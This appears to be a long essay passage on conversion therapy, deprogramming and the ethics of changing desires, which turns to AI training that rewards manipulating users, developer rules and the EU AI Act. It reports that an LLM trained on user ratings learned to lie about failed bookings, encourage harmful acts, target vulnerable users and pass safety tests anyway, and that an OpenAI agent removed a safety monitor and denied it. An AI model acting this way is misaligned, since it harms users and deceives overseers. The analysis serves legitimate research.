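By then many people in the field had turned to exit counselling, in which the family invites the group member to talk with a counsellor, often a former member of a similar group. The counsellor explains how such groups recruit and keep people. Exit counsellors usually hope the member will leave, but the member knows this and can end the conversation.

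### Whether conversion therapy works

Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It began when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association stopped doing in 1973. In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson writes that some practitioners used to make patients vomit or give them severe electric shocks, and others told them to snap an elastic band on their wrist when they had unwanted thoughts. Most practitioners now rely on talking.

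In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies published since 1960. It concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. But most of the studies were old or badly designed, so the task force could not say how often harm occurred. Jackson cites the association's finding that no evidence shows therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation.

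The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had seemed to find otherwise. His opinion carried weight because he had helped remove homosexuality from the list of mental disorders. In 2003 he published telephone interviews with 143 men and 57 women who said they had become more heterosexual and stayed that way for at least five years. By his criteria, 66% of the men and 44% of the women had achieved good heterosexual functioning.

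Spitzer had selected people who already reported a change, so the study could not show how often the therapy worked. Many of them came to him through religious ministries or therapists who promoted such change. The study also relied on participants' own accounts, and people who have spent years trying to change, in a community that praises them for succeeding, have strong reasons to believe they have changed. In 2012 Spitzer acknowledged that he had no way of knowing whether the accounts were true, and apologised to gay people.

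By contrast, Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder found few reports of success in a study published in 2002. They interviewed 202 people about attempts to change their orientation, and only 26 thought they had succeeded. This sample was skewed too, because the researchers had at first advertised for people whom conversion therapy had harmed.

### Whether it causes the harm

Larger surveys link conversion therapy to suicide attempts. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 245 LGBT adults aged 21 to 25. Of those whose parents had never tried to change their orientation, 22% had attempted suicide, compared with 48% of those whose parents had tried at home and 63% of those whose parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader. In a 2020 study of more than 25,000 LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24, Amy Green and colleagues found that those who had undergone conversion therapy had more than twice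 the odds of having attempted suicide in the past year.

These studies do not establish how much of the difference the therapy caused. Parents who send a child to a conversion therapist may also reject the child in other ways, and a teenager who is already despairing may be more likely to end up in therapy. John Blosnich and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by adjusting for abuse and other childhood adversity in a survey of about 1,500 adults. People who had undergone attempts to change them still had nearly twice the odds of having considered suicide.

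The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed that survey and argued that much of the suicidal thinking came before the therapy. Once he accounted for the timing, he found no sign that therapy increased suicidal thinking. Blosnich's group rejected his analysis. No survey of this kind can fully settle the dispute, since people report events from years earlier and those who died by suicide cannot take part, and a trial that assigned teenagers to conversion therapy would be unethical.

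There are good reasons to expect at least some harm. Jackson writes that the therapy could cause it by treating part of the patient's identity as a fault and by setting a goal the patient can't reach, so that many blame themselves when they fail. She also describes Mathew Shurka, whose therapists blamed his mother for his being gay and told him to avoid her. He barely had contact with her for three years, and he became more depressed. Even if the surveys exaggerate the therapy's effect, a practice with no proven benefit and a plausible risk of serious harm should not be offered to children.

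The harm can also appear late. Jackson reports that some people who at first described benefits later described harm. In *House Bill 26-1322* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly found that people often take years or decades to connect their distress with the therapy.

### The law in 2026

California banned conversion therapy for minors in 2012. By June 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had bans, and four more states and Puerto Rico had restrictions, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *LGBTQ Youth* (2026). These laws apply to licensed professionals, not to clergy. Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) summarises research by Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner, which found that 25 of the 30 jurisdictions with conversion therapy laws before the Supreme Court's ruling covered only minors.

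Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged her state's ban on conversion therapy. She said she only talks with clients and works towards goals they choose, which for some young clients include reducing same-sex attraction. On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with her by eight votes to one. The majority held that the ban discriminated between viewpoints when applied to talk therapy, because it allowed counsellors to support a young person's sexual orientation but not to help change it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. According to SCOTUSblog, the opinion strongly suggests that the ban would fail it.

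The Court ruled on free speech grounds and did not find that conversion therapy works or is safe. The ruling did not affect bans on physical methods, and patients can still sue for malpractice if they can prove injury. Justice Kagan, who agreed with the majority, wrote that a law restricting counsellors' speech without favouring one viewpoint would raise a harder question.

Colorado then rewrote its law. Since July 1, its definition of conversion therapy has covered attempts by licensed mental health professionals to direct a patient towards any "predetermined" orientation or gender identity, and patients injured by such attempts can sue without a time limit. Michigan agreed in July not to enforce its ban, as Pluta (2026) reports in *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*. In August a federal court revived a challenge to Washington State's law, according to Gryboski (2026) in *Christian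 Therapist's Challenge to Wash. State's 'conversion therapy' Ban Revived*.

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion warns that in the 1950s, when most experts considered homosexuality a disorder, a state could have used the same reasoning to stop counsellors from supporting gay clients. Likewise, an AI developer in 1955 who relied on expert opinion to decide which desires needed correcting would have built an assistant that tried to make gay people straight.

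### If a safe method worked

Critics of conversion therapy object that there is no illness to treat, that the therapy doesn't work, that it harms people, that parents and churches force people into it, and that people ask for it only because others have made them ashamed. These objections usually support the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. In *Born this way?* (2015), Vierra and Earp supported a ban on the existing therapies but asked what would happen if scientists developed a safe and effective method.

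The psychiatrist Robert Heath had already tried to develop a more powerful method of changing sexual orientation. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported on a 24-year-old gay man with depression and a history of drug use. They had implanted electrodes in a region of his brain where stimulation felt pleasurable. When they let him control the current, he pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a session. They also showed him a heterosexual film and arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory. Heath reported that the man later had an affair with a woman, but he also had sex with men again. The experiment provides no good evidence that the current changed his orientation.

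Suppose a pill could safely change an adult's sexual orientation, and a religious man asks for it. He is married, loves his wife and wishes he desired her instead of men. The objections that the method fails and that it harms him no longer apply. Nobody has physically forced him to ask, although coercion would remain a serious worry if parents wanted the pill for their child.

He still has no illness. But Tom's indifference to running is not an illness either, and people change many things about themselves that are not illnesses. This objection is a reason for doctors not to call the pill a cure, but it does not show that nobody may take it.

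The objection about shame is harder to answer. The man's request is sincere, like Tom's, but he might be happy with his attraction to men if his church and family accepted it. If so, his request resembles an adaptive preference, because he would be changing himself to fit a situation that others ought to change. Yet refusing him the pill would not change his church. He would still have to choose between the life he values and his desires, and other people's prejudice does not make him incapable of choosing.

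Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu argued in 2014 that changing an adult's sexual orientation might be permissible in rare cases and under strict conditions, and called for legal protection for children. Delmas replied in *Three Harms of “Conversion” Therapy* (2014). In *Sexual Reorientation in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (2018), Delmas and Sean Aas distinguish what a just society might allow from what we should allow in an unjust one.

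The distinction matters because the man's decision could affect other gay people. Suppose 100 gay people live in a hostile town, and 60 take the pill to escape harassment. Each may have chosen sensibly, but the other 40 now have fewer friends and possible partners, and their neighbours may start asking why they don't take the pill too. In a town without prejudice, someone might change their orientation in either direction out of curiosity, without putting pressure on anyone else.

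This is a better argument against offering the pill to everyone than against helping one man who has thought about it for years. An assistant with millions of users is closer to offering it to everyone. If it readily helped every ashamed user lose the desire that others condemned, it could strengthen the prejudice that made them ashamed.

### Warning signs

Several features of these cases can help a developer recognise abuse. They should not also rule out a request like Tom's.

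| Warning sign | Example | Tom's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chose the aim | Peterson's parents hired Mills | Tom chose it |
| The person can't safely refuse or leave | Scott's captors held him for five days | Tom can stop whenever he likes |
| The helpers treat objections as symptoms | Peterson's former minister blamed her hysteria on The Way's teaching | A problem if the assistant dismisses every complaint as craving |
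| The helpers keep critics away | Shurka's therapists told him to avoid his mother | A problem if the assistant discourages him from talking to his wife about it |
| The desire is a problem mainly because others condemn it | Many gay people seek change because of shame | Smoking would damage his lungs even if everyone admired it |
| The helpers count only the successes | Spitzer interviewed people who said they had changed | The assistant should also tell him about relapses |

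A fixed aim is not enough to show abuse. If we applied Colorado's word "predetermined" to all desires, Tom's programme would look suspect, because it aims from the start to make him enjoy running. It matters more that he set the aim and can drop it. But his request alone doesn't make the programme acceptable, since people also ask for conversion therapy. It helps that he has a reason to quit that doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval.

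Some of the other signs also appear in good care. Many people who give up smoking spend a few weeks avoiding friends who smoke, which is different from avoiding anyone who doubts the programme. Psychiatrists sometimes treat a manic patient's refusal as a symptom, and they are sometimes right. But they should have evidence of illness besides the refusal, and someone independent should be able to review their decision. Peterson's parents did not seek an independent review before they took her.

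Conversion therapy made many patients feel that failing to change was their own fault. Tom's assistant should also avoid making him feel this way if he relapses, because nicotine is addictive and the assistant's methods may not work.

The sign about objections is especially relevant to Leila. Her assistant may suspect that her upbringing taught her not to want an education. If she says she has thought about it and isn't interested, the assistant could take this as further proof of how thoroughly her upbringing shaped her. It would then be reasoning like the deprogrammers, and nothing she said could change its mind. Before raising the subject, it should decide what answer from her would count as a no.

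## Checking whether training rewards an AI for changing people

Deprogrammers and conversion therapists set out to change people, but an AI can learn to change people without anyone intending it. If training rewards approval, the AI can earn it by serving people better or, like the care home managers, by making them easier to please. A developer needs to know which of these the training encourages.

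### People whose judgment can change

Developers often train an AI by letting it try things and scoring the results. The scoring rule, called the reward function, defines what the AI learns to pursue. Developers usually treat this rule as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues model one that can change. Each state of mind a person can be in has its own reward function. A state of mind includes everything that affects how the person judges the AI, including their desires, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change the person's state of mind, and so change the scores the AI will receive later.

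To say that an AI influenced someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Training creates an incentive to influence people if every top-scoring strategy causes the person's reward function to depart from that baseline, even if only as a side effect of pursuing something else.

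It is often unclear what would count as doing nothing. A recommender system has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction in one example, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If Leila asks her assistant about university courses and it refuses to answer, the refusal may influence her too.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further viewing at 100.

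Suppose the training adds up Bob's scores, and Bob scores each step by the desires he has at the time. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone gives 10H.

| Steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Leaving him alone | Conspiracy theories, scored by the original Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
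| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

From three steps on, the AI does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which an AI can permanently change someone's reward function. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any average the AI could achieve without it, making the change gives the AI a higher total over a long enough period, however many points it loses at the start. Suppose the earlier figures for Ana's two lives, −6 and 5.4, are yearly scores. Steering her gains 11.4 points a year, so even if her objection to being steered subtracted 100 points, the AI would recover them within nine years.

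A critic might object that if Bob dreaded a lifetime of conspiracy theories, he would have scored the first one far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new outlook, and the two Bobs could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever. Adding the scores together also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, as Bricker had to assume when he compared different lives.

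The paper then uses the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a developer who applies one formula everywhere will treat them alike.

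### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including adding up the person's scores as they go. The table assumes that Bob starts as his original self and that the AI has at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | The AI converts him | It rewards making people easier to please |
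| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI leaves him alone | It can lock in their starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | It gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with any departure from the baseline forbidden | The AI leaves him alone | It rules out good influence too |
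| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI leaves him alone | It misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the developer | It depends on the version | The developer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The AI leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

If training uses the person's initial judgment, the AI gains nothing by changing it, but it may also resist changes that would be good for the person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he recovers. Asking him again every year may not help, because by then he will say he likes things as they are. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought.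 It may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial desires can also lead an AI to change that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. He will then hate the life and score it at −10 a step, but the AI will keep encouraging him because it still judges by his original ambition.

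Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping someone play the cooking game *Overcooked*. The player enjoys either carrying onions or carrying plates, and comes to like whichever they do more. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover is easier to please. A robot trained on real-time scores could block the plates until a plate lover carried enough onions to prefer them. If it instead went by the player's initial taste for plates, it could stop them from picking up an onion even when carrying one would help them win.

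Judging by the final self gives an AI the most freedom to change people. It rewards the AI for converting Bob even if the AI has only one step, because Bob scores that step after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot could therefore learn to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

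The natural shifts objective protects Bob, but it would still push Derek into poetry, since without the AI he would have kept his ambition. The constrained version prevents that by ruling out any departure from the baseline, which would also rule out the help Tom has asked for. None of the eight objectives represents Tom's request directly, because in this model people score what the AI does, and a second-order desire counts only if it shows up in those scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

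ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the paper's own proposal. The AI may only use strategies that every version of the person it could bring about would consider at least as good as inaction. From these, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The rule protects every version of the person, but in four of the paper's five worked examples it leads the AI to do nothing.

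The rule also gives a vote to possible selves that only a bad assistant would create. If some assistant could turn Tom into a contented smoker, that possible Tom would prefer to be left alone, and his vote would block the help the actual Tom wants. This seems a good reason not to require unanimity. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept a lot of inaction or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

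### Why shorter planning does not solve the problem

Having an AI plan less far ahead can help, as in Bob's case, where an AI that looks only two steps ahead leaves him alone. Shorter planning can make some kinds of influence impossible and leave too little time for others to earn a reward. But it can also hide the drawbacks of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will use it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait, but longer planning might also let a system discover how to make its videos habit-forming.

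An invented example from the paper shows how unpredictable the effect of changing the planning period can be. Leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction 5, so the AI leaves the person alone. Over six steps, influence earns more, with 10 points to 6. It still earns more over 15 steps, with 19 points to 15, but over 16 steps it earns 15 points and inaction 16. A developer who cut the planning period from 20 steps to 10, hoping to make the AI safer, would create an incentive to influence people.

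### What trained systems have learned

Earlier simulations by Carroll and others suggested that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement have an incentive to manipulate users. When Carroll and colleagues published their model in 2024, it was still unclear whether commercial recommenders had learned harmful strategies of this kind.

The evidence on language models is more direct. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They repeatedly let the model talk to these simulated users and then retrained it on their ratings.

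The model behaved well at first in nearly every setting, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When users of a therapy chatbot said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and rewarded encouragement, it encouraged them. When a booking failed and users couldn't see the error, it told them the booking had gone through. When users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as trying a cigarette, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

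Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were described this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so a check of its average behaviour would have found little wrong.

The remedies the researchers tried were disappointing. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

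The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would do the same. The researchers concede that their set-up for the undecided users was unrealistic. They also measured what the simulated users did and how those users rated the model, but not what the users wanted. Still, Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users suggested that real ratings may have a similar flaw.

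Companies do train models to hold people's attention. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also chose training examples partly by using models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. Seven of the eight models released to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

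These trials don't show that anyone's desires changed. People may have talked more because the characters had become more enjoyable to talk to, or because talking to them had made people want more of it. A week of engagement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the company's objective would count the second as a success.

### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran think Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule would usually recommend inaction. They propose instead that an AI should try to improve people's well-being within several limits. One limit applies to the gap between a person's expected preferences under the AI and those under a baseline. The gap may never exceed a set maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a second maximum.

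Suppose Tom's craving would stay at 8 on a ten-point scale without his assistant, and the programme brings it down to 3, a gap of 5. If the maximum is 4, the programme breaks the rule. If the maximum is 5, it passes at first, but each further week adds another 5 to the total, which reaches 50 after ten weeks even if Tom hasn't changed since the first. As written, the formula will eventually forbid any lasting change, including the one he asked for. Kanwal and Tran also describe the maximum as a limit on speed, but it limits the size of the gap, so an assistant could make the whole permitted change in a day. A better rule would measure how much the gap grows each week.

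The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor fit for some cases, such as addiction or discrimination, because the person's existing course may already be harmful. Tom is addicted to nicotine, and discrimination may have narrowed Leila's desires, so staying close to that baseline could preserve the damage in both cases.

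Another of their limits requires that the person, looking back, not be too dissatisfied with how things went. The AI must judge this by the person's preferences at the end of the period, which it has had the most opportunity to shape. A converted Bob would easily be satisfied enough to meet this requirement. If Ana were likely to regret giving up surgery, her assistant could meet it either by changing its plan or by making her less prone to regret.

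This limit therefore does not by itself avoid the circularity problem. The cap on influence restricts how much approval the AI can manufacture, but then the protection comes from the cap. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could instead ask for approval over a longer period, but lasting approval may only mean that the AI changed the person thoroughly.

Their rule about facts would probably help Ana more. It forbids the AI from increasing the errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Her assistant says only true things, but it breaks the rule if it dwells on night shifts until she overestimates how miserable surgeons are. They also want an AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants, which would count against letting Ana miss the medical school deadline.

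### When an assistant holds people back

A developer worried about all this might make an assistant stick closely to what its user has valued so far. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in July 2026, models a drawback of doing so. Each simulated user has a set of values, and the values that work best in their society gradually change. Users learn from their surroundings, but each has an assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user back towards it.

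For a single user in a steadily changing society, the researchers derive how far the user's values end up behind:

lag = speed of social change × (pull + updating) ÷ (updating × learning)

"Pull" is the strength of the assistant's influence, "updating" is how quickly it revises its record of the user, and "learning" is how quickly the user adapts unaided. With the paper's default values of 0.002 for social change, 0.1 for updating and 0.05 for learning, a user lags by 0.04 if the assistant has no pull. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. If the assistant with a pull of 0.5 revised its record five times as fast, the lag would fall to 0.08.

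Users may not notice the problem. In the model, they trust an assistant that shares their values, so they keep using it while both fall behind. After a sudden change in society, strongly anchored users took much longer to recover, and some remained stuck. The researchers suggest that assistants should update their records faster and weaken their pull on users who are struggling to adapt.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that society is moving in the right direction, because any lag counts as a loss in the model. The paper admits that anchoring could protect people if, for example, their society were abandoning human rights. If Leila had grown up valuing education in a country that was now closing its schools to girls, an assistant that preserved her old values might benefit her greatly, but its effect would count as harm in the model.

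Even so, the paper shows that an AI can influence people by agreeing with them. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an assistant influences someone if it converts them or keeps them from changing as they otherwise would.

### Companies' motives or badly chosen objectives

In her account of legitimate value change, Ammann stresses the person's control over the process. She traces much of the danger to companies. A company with enough power over what people see can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict and more profitable. She imagines an assistant that gets better at guessing what someone wants for dinner by narrowing their tastes until they always want a burger and fries.

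Carroll replied that making people predictable is only one possible result. An AI might make someone's desires less stable if that earned it more reward, and clickbait can do this by accident. Carroll also thought that blaming companies' motives misses the central problem, which is that even a company that cared only about its users would have to specify which changes in their values were acceptable. If it got this wrong, the AI could learn to change those values in harmful ways to maximise its reward.

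Ammann largely agreed but added that the pressure could come from competition between companies, which may keep choosing whichever AI systems steer people most profitably, even if no single system plans to steer them.

Carroll's argument shows that good motives are not enough. Bob's case supports this, since a well-meaning developer might think that adding up his satisfaction was the kindest thing to do. But Meta's characters became more engaging because the company wanted engagement and trained for it, not because someone wrote down the wrong objective. Better objectives will do little for users if companies have reasons not to adopt them.

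A developer that wants to check its training could adapt Bob's example. It could train the assistant on simulated users whose desires can change, then score the results once by the desires those users started with and once by the desires they ended with. A large difference would suggest that the assistant was earning some of its reward by changing the people who judged it. The developer could also include a comparison group without the assistant to see whether the assistant was holding users back. Since Williams and colleagues' model mistreated only one user in 50, the developer should look beyond averages to small groups, such as people who mention ambitions they are unlikely to achieve. Tom's programme could also produce a large difference, so someone would still have to read the conversations to see what each user had asked for.

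## Applying company rules and the law

A developer can also tell its model in writing how to treat people, whatever the training rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such documents, and governments have started to legislate. Most of these rules cover manipulation, decisions or types of product and don't mention desires, so applying them to Tom, Leila and Ana takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

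The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone the model's work affects.

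A model that looks beyond people's literal words might start acting on what it thinks they would want if they were wiser. OpenAI addresses this in a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It says GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

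Under this rule, reflective endorsement is only a reason to raise something with the person. Ana's assistant could tell her that it thinks she would be happier in another career, but it could not steer her there based on that prediction. The rule also mostly avoids the circularity problem, because Ana would reflect before anything had changed her desires.

The new Spec also covers a case very similar to Alice's burger. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one, describes a user who has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. GPT would break the rule by placing the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or by refusing outright, which takes that request too far. It should instead ask whether the user intended this as an exception or would like to wait before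 deciding.

That seems right for the cake example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and self-binding raises many difficult cases. Suppose Tom tells his assistant to ignore any later request to stop the programme, and then asks it to stop. If the assistant asks whether he means it, he will say yes. The cake example suggests that the assistant should then stop, but OpenAI could have chosen an example that clearly answered the question.

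Two other additions would help Leila. GPT should distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred, and it should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Leila has said that she never wanted to study. The assistant inferred that her upbringing caused this, and it should not store that inference as a fact about her.

### What other developers can do with GPT

Much of the Spec consists of defaults that people can change, including the default of approaching questions objectively. OpenAI's fixed rules have the most authority, followed by its settings for particular products, instructions from developers who build on its models, and instructions from users. If Ana is using a careers app, the company that runs it could therefore instruct GPT to argue for safer careers.

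OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits what the company could do. It lists "red-line principles" that apply wherever OpenAI's models run, and one prohibits using the models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the new version. OpenAI also promises that people can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only for its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it. The rules would probably allow the app to argue openly for safer careers but not to do so secretly, and Ana may have no way to tell which it is doing.

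Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its current approach, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. The document generally favors good judgment over strict rules, on the grounds that judgment can adapt to new situations. Lawfare describes the constitution's values as overriding any other instructions, whether from Anthropic or a user.

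The constitution is stricter about manipulation than this preference for judgment might suggest. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them.

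Ana's assistant fails all of these tests. Its warmth about other careers gives her no information about them, and the steering depends on her not knowing about it. Tom's case is less clear, because he has asked for new habits and associations, which work partly without reasons. Claude would pass the disclosure test if it praised his runs and he knew why. It is harder to say whether Claude would also be bypassing his rational agency. The sensible reading is that a person exercises that agency when he picks the method, but Claude would then have to judge which methods he has really picked.

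The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic or moralising, and not to try to maximise engagement. It is fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn programming and can rely on Claude to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other sources of support.

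Asking whether a person endorses their reliance is a sound test when the reliance hasn't shaped their opinion of it, as is usually the case for a programmer. The test is weaker for companionship, since people in Akbulut and colleagues' trial grew more accepting of chatbot friendship while using a chatbot. A year of relying on Claude might itself lead someone to endorse that reliance. A better test would be to ask what they would have thought of it before they started.

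Anthropic accepts that strict rules make sense in some circumstances, including when mistakes would be very serious and when a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Secretly changing someone's ambitions seems to fit both. But the constitution reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons, and manipulating a single user is not among them. Anthropic treats honesty as close to absolute, so this omission may make little practical difference. As with OpenAI, the document describes an aim, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always meet it.

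### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if every one of its elements is present:

| Element | What the Act requires | Ana's steering |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably present, since the assistant hides its aim and uses warmth as a reward |
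| Distorted behaviour | The technique aims to distort the person's behaviour materially, or has that effect | Present if she doesn't apply to train as a surgeon |
| Impaired decision | It appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, and she makes one she would not otherwise have made | Probably present, since she doesn't know why surgery has lost its appeal |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to | Disputed |

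In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. So although the first element sounds as if it requires someone to have planned the manipulation, a developer could not show that it is unmet just by pointing out that it never told the assistant to steer Ana. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which make the final decision on what the Act means.

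The second element concerns behaviour, so the ban covers a change in a person's desires only if it affects what they do. If an assistant changed what Ana wanted but she applied to medical school anyway, out of habit or to please her parents, the ban would not apply.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. It might protect Leila if a company used her poverty or isolation to push her towards an expensive course. It probably wouldn't protect Ana at midnight after a failed exam, because being tired and upset is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

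### Whether beneficial steering escapes the ban

Covert steering that actually benefits someone and harms nobody else probably falls outside the ban. The Commission nearly confirms this with the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. Quitting may be uncomfortable and stressful, but the Commission regards the discomfort as temporary and outweighed by the health benefit, so it does not consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm. Because this reasoning depends on harm, it would also apply to a smoker who had never asked for subliminal help.

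Nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a benefit in the smoking case, but not in Ana's, and the Act does not specify whose judgment decides. If a regulator asks Ana after the steering, she will say she is content, because the assistant will have removed the evidence of harm by changing her. By the desires she had before the steering, losing her chance of becoming a surgeon is a serious loss. A regulator could also measure the loss in money. If a surgeon's career would pay her €1 million more over her lifetime, her one-in-five chance of it was worth €200,000, although it is unsettled whether a lost chance of this kind counts as harm under the Act.

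The Act's wording fits badly with the appealing argument that Ana's loss of control over her own ambitions is itself the significant harm. The Act already requires an impaired decision as a separate element, so if impairment always counted as significant harm, the harm requirement would be redundant. A regulator would have a better case if it looked at everyone the assistant steered, because a system that talked thousands of people out of their careers would very likely do serious harm to some of them, even if Ana was not one.

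The Act allows some therapy and persuasion. Its preamble exempts lawful psychological treatment of a mental disease when practitioners follow medical standards, for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. An ordinary assistant would not qualify for this exemption just because its steering was meant to help. Under the Commission's guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information, and supports a person's ability to weigh that information and choose freely. Telling Ana her odds and recommending another career would easily qualify. Her assistant's secret steering would not, but it would be illegal under the Act only if it also met the harm requirement.

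### Laws on AI therapy and companions

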